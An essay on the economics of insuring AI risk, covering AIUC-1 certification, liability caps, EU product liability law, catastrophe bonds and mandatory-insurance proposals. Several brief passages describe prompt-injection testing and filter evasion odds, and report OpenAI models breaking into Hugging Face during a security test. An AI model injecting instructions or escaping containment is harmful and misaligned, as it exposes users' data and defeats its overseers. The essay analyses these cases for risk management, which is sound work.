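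Limits are low partly because one faulty model, like a failed cloud provider, could lead to claims from many customers at once. RAND also describes a less familiar danger it calls legal shock: a court might rule that a common way of using AI is unlawful, exposing many companies to lawsuits over things they had already done. Testing or monitoring an AI system would give an insurer little warning of such a ruling.

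AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are managing general agents, which means they design and sell policies while other insurers put up most or all of the money for claims. Two insurers in the Lloyd's market, Chaucer and Axis Capital, back Armilla's cover. This arrangement lets AI specialists examine the customer. However, the firm that employs them may not bear the full cost of a poor examination, although its backers can withdraw.

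Leung and colleagues checked each product against a list of 55 threats, such as biased decisions and stolen data. They judged from public materials that AIUC covered 44 of them, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and aiSure 12. They treat these counts as upper limits because the contracts may cover less than the insurers advertise.

#### How a performance guarantee works

aiSure makes the insured event easy to measure. Munich Re and the customer first choose a measure of performance, such as accuracy, for one particular use of an AI system. They then agree on the level the system must reach. If it later falls below that level, the policy pays. When the customer is a company selling AI, it can offer its own buyers a performance guarantee, and Munich Re covers what the company owes them under it. Munich Re insures an AI tool for screening mortgages in this way, after evaluating the tool itself.

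The insurer has a reason to test the system first, because setting the performance level too high would lead to constant claims. Measuring performance afterwards also reveals a decline before anyone sues.

The guarantee gives less reason to improve a system that is already above the agreed level. Suppose a mortgage tool handles 100,000 applications a year and must be 95 per cent accurate. If its accuracy falls from 98 to 96 per cent, its errors double from 2,000 to 4,000, but the policy pays nothing. A tool could also meet the overall target while wrongly rejecting many applicants from one group.

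#### Deployers that use someone else's model

AXA XL's cover applies to firms that develop or run their own generative AI and excludes firms that only use an outside service such as ChatGPT. Such deployers are harder to insure because a retailer that pays for access to a chatbot, unlike the model's owner, usually can't show an insurer where the training data came from or how the model was tested.

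But a deployer still decides what the AI may do, what data it can see, and when an employee must approve its decisions. An insurer could examine all of these without access to the model. Before offering cover, Beazley's underwriters already require customers to answer standard questions about how they govern AI. Cyber insurers' experience suggests that the usefulness of such a questionnaire depends on how well the insurer checks the answers.

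The insurer QBE offers to pay fines under the EU's AI Act if the customer can show that it follows the Act's rules on governance, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. This condition gives firms a reason to comply, but it also makes the cover less valuable, since the firms that meet it are the least likely to be fined.

### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC links its insurance to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it developed for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society.

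A company seeking certification first specifies which product the audit will cover and what that product can do, because a customer service agent that can issue refunds needs different safeguards from one that only answers questions. The company then collects evidence that it has the required safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can access and a plan for responding when it fails. Testers try to trick the agent into errors such as revealing private data or inventing a company policy. An independent auditor reviews the evidence and the test results. If the product passes, it receives a certificate that lasts a year, provided the company repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

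The repeated tests are the most promising part. A company can replace the model behind its agent in an afternoon, so last year's test may have been run on a different product. Drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study also drove less safely once their insurer stopped monitoring them, which is another reason to keep testing.

Passing a test doesn't make an agent secure against a determined attacker. According to Leung and colleagues, filters are about 95 per cent accurate against known attacks that use hidden instructions. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would need 14 attempts for a better than even chance of success. It is safer to limit what the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, reads material from strangers and can send information out. Removing any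 one of these abilities blocks the theft, even if the filter fails.

A pass-or-fail certificate works more like a refusal to insure than a discount. A company just below the standard has a strong reason to improve, but one above it gains nothing from further safety unless the insurer also considers the detailed results. Customers may add to the pressure to get certified. Leung and colleagues note that AI companies use Armilla's product warranty to stand out when selling to large firms, and a certificate can serve the same purpose. In California construction, the risk of losing contracts may similarly have made experience rating more effective.

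AIUC has a conflict of interest of its own, because it can sell more insurance if more companies pass certification. But expensive claims from certified products could damage its reputation with its backers. AIUC also employs Trout, so independent research on whether certified agents fail less often would be especially valuable.

### Malpractice cover for medical AI

A patient harmed because a doctor followed an AI system's bad advice can bring an ordinary malpractice claim. If the doctor's policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may well have to pay. ISO's exclusions apply to general liability and products cover, so they don't affect such claims. Malpractice premiums depend mainly on specialty and location, so a doctor who checks the AI's advice carefully would probably pay the same as one who doesn't.

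Some insurers that cover architects and engineers began excluding specifications, code and drawings produced by AI from policies that started in January 2026. They cited research in which legal and general-purpose AI tools gave false answers between 20 and 88 per cent of the time, but tests of those tools are weak evidence about engineering drawings. If malpractice insurers adopted a similar exclusion, the doctor or hospital would have to pay for an AI system's mistakes.

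In Utah, an AI system from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions without a doctor taking part in the decision. Doctronic has said it bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI itself and holds it to the same level of responsibility as a doctor. The premium for such a policy could reflect conduct more closely than a doctor's premium does, because a single AI system makes the same kind of decision for thousands of patients. The insurer could have doctors check a sample of these decisions and base the premium on the error rate, without waiting for a patient to sue.

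### How the leading developers cover themselves

By October 2025 OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, less than the private liability insurance that every American nuclear site must carry. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide the leading models.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic added that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

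Developers therefore bear much of their own risk. If OpenAI owed $2 billion and its insurers paid $300 million, it would pay the other 85 per cent itself. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used in training, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Anthropic can afford losses of that size. It has about $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the settlement equals a little over 1 per cent of that. But it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so the victims of a very large accident might have to compete with its suppliers for what was left.

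OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, as Microsoft, Meta and Google have done for some cyber and online risks. Unless the captive buys reinsurance from outsiders, any loss stays within the corporate group, so the group's financial stake in avoiding it is unchanged. A captive can set money aside and organise claims handling, but it doesn't bring in an outside insurer with its own reason to inspect the developer.

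Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an AI service whose error leads to a $2 million payment to a patient. The hospital could recover at most $200,000 from the developer, and the hospital or its insurer would bear the other $1.8 million. The contract doesn't bind the patient, who might still be able to sue the developer directly.

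Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that the AI's output infringes someone's rights. So deployers get the most help from developers with copyright claims and the least with claims over injuries, discrimination or defamation.

### What AI has cost so far

The available figures count different things, and none gives the yearly chance that a typical deployer will face a claim.

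| Source | What it counts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, as analysed by RAND | 713 public incidents involving generative AI | 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes |
| Database of AI Litigation, as analysed by RAND | 249 lawsuits over generative AI | 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained models |
| Stanford AI Index | AI incidents in 2025 | 362, up 55% in a year |
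| Wolfe Research | Consumer lawsuits related to AI against American businesses in 2025 | About 800, up 140% in a year |
| Testudo | All American lawsuits over generative AI since 2021 | Nearly 11 times as many by 2025 |

Sellers (2026) observes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers account for very little of RAND's data. Many deepfakes come from fraudsters and propagandists, who don't buy liability insurance for what they do. The copyright suits are mostly against developers. Some of the other 99 lawsuits, such as those over what a chatbot told its users, are probably against developers too.

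Deployers may face more claims than this suggests. Wolfe Research counted three times as many lawsuits in one year as the litigation database holds in total, presumably because it used a broader definition of AI. Incident databases also miss incidents that never become public. If an AI system causes a bank to wrongly refuse a loan, the bank and the applicant may never find out.

Insurers' records have a similar gap. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's yearly survey, but that it isn't among the top 20 causes of insurance claims. Allianz thinks that insurers record many AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' claims, and that most insurers can't track AI's part in them. Its head of AI claims calls the confirmed losses "the tip of the iceberg". He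 may be right, but without that tracking there is little evidence of how many more there are.

The size of a loss is as hard to predict as its frequency. Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong information about fares. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who faked a video call with its executives, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books. CSIS lists these together as losses from AI, but only Air Canada was liable as a deployer. Arup was the victim of a crime, and Anthropic's settlement concerned how it built its models. Together, the three cases give an insurer little basis for pricing cover for a hospital's diagnostic tool.

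Weak data may also explain why some firms hesitate to buy. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90 per cent wanted cover for AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Neil Kessler, who runs the specialist broker CRC Specialty, is less confident that they will buy it in practice and thinks it may take real losses to persuade them, according to *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026).

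### Whether premiums follow safety

Insurers that exclude AI pay no AI claims, so a firm's precautions save them nothing that they could pass on. Where policies don't mention AI, the premium pass-through (t) for an AI precaution is probably close to zero, at least until a firm has had claims. Prices for policies that cover AI by name are hard for outsiders to study. RAND found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market, where insurers must submit their policy forms, and often their rates, to state regulators. Researchers could calculate t for workers' compensation because the pricing formula was public, but they have no such formula for AI.

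Leung and colleagues examined public descriptions of the policies and found that they did not appear to price the risk that comes from how a customer sets up its AI. A firm might therefore get no discount for stopping its agent from sending data to outsiders, even though this is one of the most reliable protections against theft. Leung and colleagues think insurers should first use such safeguards to decide whom to cover and on what conditions. Cyber insurers did something similar when they began to require multi-factor authentication.

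A firm can estimate its own t by asking an insurer for two quotes. For example, the insurer might charge $150,000 for an agent that can send emails without approval and $130,000 if an employee must approve each email. If the approval step would cut the insurer's expected payments by $50,000 a year, the $20,000 discount gives a t of 0.4. This requires a good estimate of the reduction in risk, which most deployers lack.

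A low number of claims would not be enough to show that a policy made AI safer, since careful firms may be the ones that buy it. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo have been selling their policies for less than two years, so few of the lawsuits those policies might have prevented would have finished by now. Munich Re is best placed to run a useful test, because it has offered aiSure since 2018 and works with measured error rates. It could compare the change in error rates for systems that gained cover with the change for similar systems whose owners applied but did not buy.

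## How cover would change the incentives of AI developers and deployers

An insurer that charges less when an employee approves an agent's emails rewards a precaution the deployer controls, but the deployer usually can't retrain the model that writes those emails. If the cheapest way to prevent an accident is to change the model, the deployer's premium will help only if it influences the developer.

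### What each firm controls

A deployer chooses an AI system, decides which tasks to use it for, and sets the system's permissions and the rules for human review. The developer decides how to train the model, how thoroughly to test it and whether to release it.

Suppose an AI system writes instructions for patients leaving hospital and sometimes gets a drug dose wrong. Each hospital could pay a pharmacist $50,000 a year to check the doses, or $50 million a year across 1,000 hospitals. If the developer could remove most of the errors for $5 million, relying on the hospitals alone would be wasteful. The hospitals would still need to do some checking, because they know which patients a wrong dose would hurt most.

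Some accidents involve no deployer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so no customer's premium could have given OpenAI a reason to contain them better. In other cases, one firm is both developer and deployer. Tech Policy Press reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google for $110 million over false AI-generated search results about the company. Google builds the AI and runs the search engine, so an insurer that charged Google more for such errors would be charging the firm that can fix them.

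### How a deployer's premium could reach the developer

If insurers charged less to cover firms that use safer models, developers would have a commercial reason to make their models safer. A developer with 10,000 business customers that each pay it $200,000 a year would lose $20 million in annual sales if 1 per cent of them switched to a rival to get cheaper insurance. But a deployer would probably not change supplier to save a few thousand dollars, especially if it had already built its software around one model.

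Insurers would also have to know which model each customer uses and how safe it is. CSIS reports that they can't see which models their customers run, what customers use them for, or whether the safeguards that customers describe exist. It cites a Geneva Association assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for insurability and strained five more. CSIS regards insurers' lack of information as the most basic failure, because fixing it would make the others easier to fix.

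A contract can shift the cost to the developer more directly. Before covering a deployer, an insurer could require the deployer to get an indemnity from the developer, which is a promise to pay the deployer's losses. A large bank might have the bargaining power to get one, but a small clinic that accepts the developer's standard terms does not. The leading developers mostly limit their indemnities to copyright claims, as the previous section described.

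Even without an indemnity, an insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its policyholder's right to sue whoever else was responsible, which is called subrogation. The insurer gets only the rights its policyholder had, so a liability cap in the developer's contract normally limits the insurer too. Suppose an AI system causes one $2 million accident at each of 100 hospitals, and each contract caps the developer's liability at $200,000. The hospitals and their insurers could recover at most $20 million of the $200 million from the developer. If the developer could have prevented all 100 accidents for $30 million, these contracts gave it no financial reason to do so.

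Deployers can pass losses on to their own customers in the same way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's clients bear the losses its AI agent causes. Clients then have a reason to watch the agent closely, but they can do even less than the bank to improve the model.

### Who is liable in Europe and the United States

A liability cap doesn't bind injured patients, so the developer's incentive to invest in safety depends partly on whether they can sue it directly. Such suits are about to become easier in the European Union.

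The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It also makes claims easier to prove, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes. Courts can order firms to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

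The directive applies to products that firms put on the market after 8 December 2026. All 27 member states had to write it into national law by 9 December, but many were late.

| Country | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania | Finished by August 2026 |
| Germany | Parliament passed the law in October 2026 |
| Austria | No government bill before parliament on 4 December 2026 |
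| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress by August 2026 |

The German date comes from the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the Austrian position comes from Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The delays matter because people can normally use a directive against a private company only after their country has put it into law.

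Several of the new rules cover things AI developers control. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, for as long as it controls the software. Under the German law, consumers can also claim for lost data (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). According to ActuIA, a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable as well, so a company that puts its name on another firm's model takes on a manufacturer's responsibility.

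However, ActuIA explains that the directive covers harm to people but not money they lose because of an agent's mistake. Firms may also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Finland excludes this defence and Germany keeps it. The defence could be important for AI because a developer that would not have to pay for dangers nobody yet understands may gain little from looking for them.

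A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have filled some of these gaps. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. One Green member wanted the law to cover testing and development too, which would include accidents like the one at Hugging Face. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed how difficult it is to divide responsibility among the firms that build and use an AI system.

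American law gives developers less certainty about what they owe. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. The law he signed in September 2025, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it doesn't focus on who pays for harm.

Many tort scholars think AI decisions are so opaque that victims will rarely be able to prove that a developer was negligent or its product defective. According to Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, these scholars usually propose making commercial suppliers pay regardless of fault and relying on the suppliers' insurance to compensate victims. Geistfeld thinks the standard theory tilts the analysis towards that proposal.

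Another obstacle arises when the developer and deployer are in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's open model, and the chatbot gives false health advice. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled, so an insurer would have good reason to charge the local company for the risk and little reason to charge the developer.

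### A deployer's stake

Suppose a solvent bank could owe $2 million if its AI system made a serious mistake. Without insurance, its stake is the full $2 million. If it buys ample cover with a $100,000 deductible, and its premium returns 30 per cent of any saving to the bank (t = 0.3), its stake falls to $670,000:

$0.1 million + 0.3 × ($2 million − $0.1 million) = $0.67 million

If human review cuts the yearly chance of the mistake from 4 to 2 per cent, it is worth $40,000 a year to the uninsured bank but only $13,400 to the insured one. If the review costs $30,000 a year, the insured bank has no financial reason to pay for it. The insurer could change that by raising t to about 0.74, but it would need to know in detail how much the review helps. Making human review a condition of the policy would be simpler.

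An insurer could also refuse to cover AI at all. Tech Policy Press argues that this might improve safety, because companies that have to pay for AI's mistakes themselves will demand better standards. Advisers have already told companies worried about losing cover to keep a list of their AI systems, test them independently for bias and leave important decisions to people. This doesn't show that companies have followed the advice.

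The argument is sound for the bank. An exclusion restores its stake to $2 million, the same as if it had never bought insurance, and that makes the review worth buying. But a deployer with $300,000 in assets would have a stake of $300,000 under the exclusion, compared with $670,000 under the policy. In this example, the exclusion makes deployers with more than $670,000 in assets more careful and poorer ones less careful, and it may leave the poorer ones' victims unpaid.

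Exclusions could also reduce AI accidents by discouraging companies from using AI. Tech Policy Press quotes a European parliamentary adviser's concern that this would hurt small European companies in particular. It would make people safer only if what the companies did instead caused less harm, and employees doing the same work would also make mistakes.

### A developer's stake

Large developers can lose far more than a typical deployer. A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in assets and could cause either a $1 billion or a $100 billion accident. The table shows its stake in each, with a t of 0.5 and no deductible except in the fifth row.

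| Insurance | Stake in a $1 billion accident | Stake in a $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| First $0.3 billion of the loss | $0.85 billion | $20.15 billion |
| First $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $21 billion |
| First $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $30 billion |
| $2 billion, after the developer has paid $20 billion | $1 billion | $21 billion |
| First $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $45 billion |

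A policy of $0.3 billion, about what OpenAI had bought by October 2025, barely changes the developer's incentive to prevent the larger accident. A $50 billion policy more than doubles that incentive. A precaution that halved a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the accident would be worth $10 million a year to the uninsured developer, $22.5 million to the one with $50 billion of cover, and $50 million to society. Even with the larger policy, the developer would therefore take into account less than half of the benefit.

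No insurer sells a policy that large. Trout examined the biggest policies that companies such as airlines and nuclear operators carry and estimated that a single company could buy no more than about $20 billion of cover in total. Existing policies also almost always exclude acts of war, radioactive contamination and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are some of the ways an AI catastrophe could happen.

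The same policy that makes the developer more careful about the $100 billion accident also halves its reason to prevent the $1 billion one, as the middle column shows. According to Trout, the law professor Gabriel Weil would avoid this by having the insurance start only after the developer has used up its own assets. The developer's stake in the smaller accident would then stay at $1 billion (fifth row). But because the insurer would pay nothing until the developer had lost everything, it would have less reason to care about ordinary failures that might warn of worse ones.

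Insurance cannot increase what the richest developers stand to lose from any loss that private insurers could fully cover, because these developers could already pay for it themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars when Trout wrote in 2025. Trout thought a $20 billion liability could bankrupt many smaller companies, but was unsure whether it could bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's cash reserves now make it less likely that such a liability would bankrupt the company, despite its spending commitments.

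Trout therefore doubts that being judgment-proof is the main reason developers might take too little care. He guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

### Crude prices or direct regulation

Both examples depend on t, which Schwarcz and Wolff expect to stay low for AI safety. In their article on cyber insurance, they predict that insurers will price AI cover by a company's size and industry, as most cyber insurers do. Data on past accidents are scarce and quickly go out of date. Examining an AI system is expensive, and an insurer trying to win customers in a growing market may skip it. AI losses also fall under many kinds of policy, so an insurer has fewer chances to build expertise in one place.

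They accept that many AI accidents should be easier to predict than most cyber losses, because these accidents are simple malfunctions, whereas most cyber losses come from criminals who adapt to new defences. But they think AI changes too fast for this to help insurers much outside narrow, established uses.

Schwarcz and Wolff also cite surveys to show how little companies know about securing AI. In one by Accenture, only 20 per cent of companies were confident that they could protect their generative AI models against cyber risks. In another by IBM, 13 per cent had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those had no access controls for their AI systems. The IBM result partly undercuts their argument, because an insurer can ask whether a customer controls who can use its AI systems without understanding how a neural network works. But the survey can't tell us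 how much access controls help unless we also know how many of the other companies had them.

They would rather have the government require companies to test and audit their AI systems before accidents happen and to report any harms. They admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Their strongest argument is that relying on insurers can delay regulation. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks only after the government had spent years hoping that insurers would collect the data.

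In his reply, Trout argues that missing data is a smaller problem for AI than it was for nuclear power, because an insurer can cheaply attack a working AI system to see how it fails. He adds that a government agency would lack expertise too, since most of it is in AI companies. Insurers that cannot set accurate prices can still refuse to cover a company that lacks basic protections.

Trout's answer is fairly convincing for deployers, because an insurer can check whether an agent may send money without approval. It is much less clear what test would show that a developer's next model is safe, and passing tests designed for the last model may not be enough. Schwarcz and Wolff's reporting rules would help both insurers and regulators, so governments do not have to choose between the two approaches.

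### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Trout finished his research before he joined AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and the company did not fund it. He mainly proposes a different kind of insurer from AIUC, but the company could still benefit if governments came to see insurance as a way to govern AI.

He first asks what would make firms careless even without insurance, and whether insurers could correct it. He expects cover to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a developer's customers. Competition already encourages developers to fix constant mistakes, because customers will abandon a model that makes them, but it gives developers much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that harms strangers.

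Competition may make such disasters more likely, because a developer that stops to test its model risks falling behind. Safety research also helps rivals who did not pay for it. If one company caused an accident as notorious as Three Mile Island, the public might turn against all AI developers, yet each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. Finally, the developer most willing to release a dangerous model may be the one that most underestimates the danger. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of hurried safety tests and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey does not show that insurers would get more safety work done.

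Trout thinks a law that makes companies buy insurance could help or achieve almost nothing, depending on its design.

| | The design Trout rejects | The design Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small ones | Named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons |
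| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Insuring through a subsidiary | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Likely result | Insurers compete on price and exclude catastrophes | One specialised insurer inspects every major developer |

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer some hundreds of millions of dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. But Trout expects insurers to refuse to offer much more than $500 million, so a law that simply required $2 billion could halt AI development because developers couldn't buy that much cover.

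He proposes that developers form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did for property cover. If they failed to, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly, much as Massachusetts did for malpractice in 1975. Developers would prefer the mutual because it would return surplus premiums to them, and they could lend it engineers who understand the technology.

A mutual would also give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety. If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so a developer might not want a rival's engineers inspecting its unreleased model. It would also be awkward for a mutual with only five members to punish one of them.

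The price of the mandated cover would do little to change developers' incentives. In the table of stakes, $2 billion of cover raises the developer's stake in a $100 billion accident by 5 per cent. If the proposal works, it will be because a specialised insurer inspects developers, pays for research and refuses to cover those that ignore it. The nuclear example makes this plausible but does not prove it.

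Trout acknowledges a danger in his preference for a single insurer. Under the negligence rule, courts often judge a firm by what the rest of its industry does. An insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping that standard low, because research that revealed a better precaution might make all its customers look negligent. Trout therefore wants developers to pay for the named catastrophes regardless of fault. Without this change in the law, the insurer would have good reason to help developers meet the existing standard but much less reason to improve it.

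### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also buy protection from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version of the catastrophe bonds that help insurers pay for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

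The yearly payment would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's safety, which is a form of risk-based pricing. The article assumes investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year on average and would demand 10 to 14 per cent in return. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

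The starting amounts are too small to change much. If a better safety score cut a developer's rate from 14 to 10 per cent, the developer would save $4 million a year on $100 million of cover. The article estimates that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. A public index might influence them more through their reputation than through the price of cover.

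The bond's terms also have to define which events trigger a payout. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying as soon as something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, is faster but might miss the catastrophe. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, but this would weaken each developer's incentive to invest in safety.

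Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes rarely cause stock markets to fall. An AI disaster would probably reduce the share prices of AI companies, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at once and may demand a higher return. According to the article, if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. It might also mean only that investors did not understand the risk.

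### Compulsory insurance or paid certifiers

American lawmakers have recently been more interested in private inspectors than in insurance. In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil (2026) compares the bill with similar state measures in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

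| Measure | Position in July 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced | Requires audits by licensed organisations that report to federal officials |
| California, SB 813 | Failed | Would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards |
| Connecticut | Enacted | Lets the state approve up to five certifiers, whose approval helps a developer in court |
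| Virginia | Study ordered | Asks a state commission to consider the approach |

Weil does not describe any of these as requiring insurance or rewarding developers for having it. California's and Connecticut's measures reward certification instead. A complete shield from lawsuits, which California's bill came close to offering, would leave a certified developer with no stake in the harms the shield covered. The developer would have a strong reason to meet the certification requirements but no legal reason to exceed them.

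Weil's main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that issued risky securities could shop around for a favourable rating. The government could take away a lenient inspector's licence, but it would need technical expertise to identify one, and it would be relying on private inspectors because it lacked that expertise.

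An insurer has to pay if a developer it approves causes harm. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers inspect them or hire experts to do so. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as training a more capable model or letting anyone download a model, would require a new assessment.

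An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, which gives it an advantage over a certifier that loses nothing when it is wrong. But developers would choose and pay their insurers, as they do certifiers, and an insurer can collect premiums for years before a large claim arrives. American liability insurers cut prices to win customers in the early 1980s and later suffered losses. Trout expects similar price-cutting if many insurers compete to cover AI, so he prefers a single insurer. Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate. The evidence from directors' and officers' insurance favours Trout, because insurers there seldom monitored companies for fear of losing their business.

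Weil accepts that insurers would have little reason to price the worst disasters, because they would go bankrupt too. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that developers share the cost of any catastrophe one of them causes, as owners of nuclear reactors do, and that courts award punitive damages after a near miss. Because American law limits insurance for punitive damages, developers would probably have to pay much of that penalty themselves.

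Weil also expects precautions against ordinary losses to reduce the risk of catastrophe, since better security and closer monitoring help prevent both. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good example, because the same failure of containment could have done far more damage. The overlap is less certain for other dangers. An insurer that mostly pays for data theft and faulty advice may never ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the law requires it to cover that risk.

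Weil thinks Congress could add an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act with a simple amendment, because the bill already provides for licensed inspectors and federal oversight. Congress would still have to decide how much cover to require and whether a developer could buy it from its own subsidiary.
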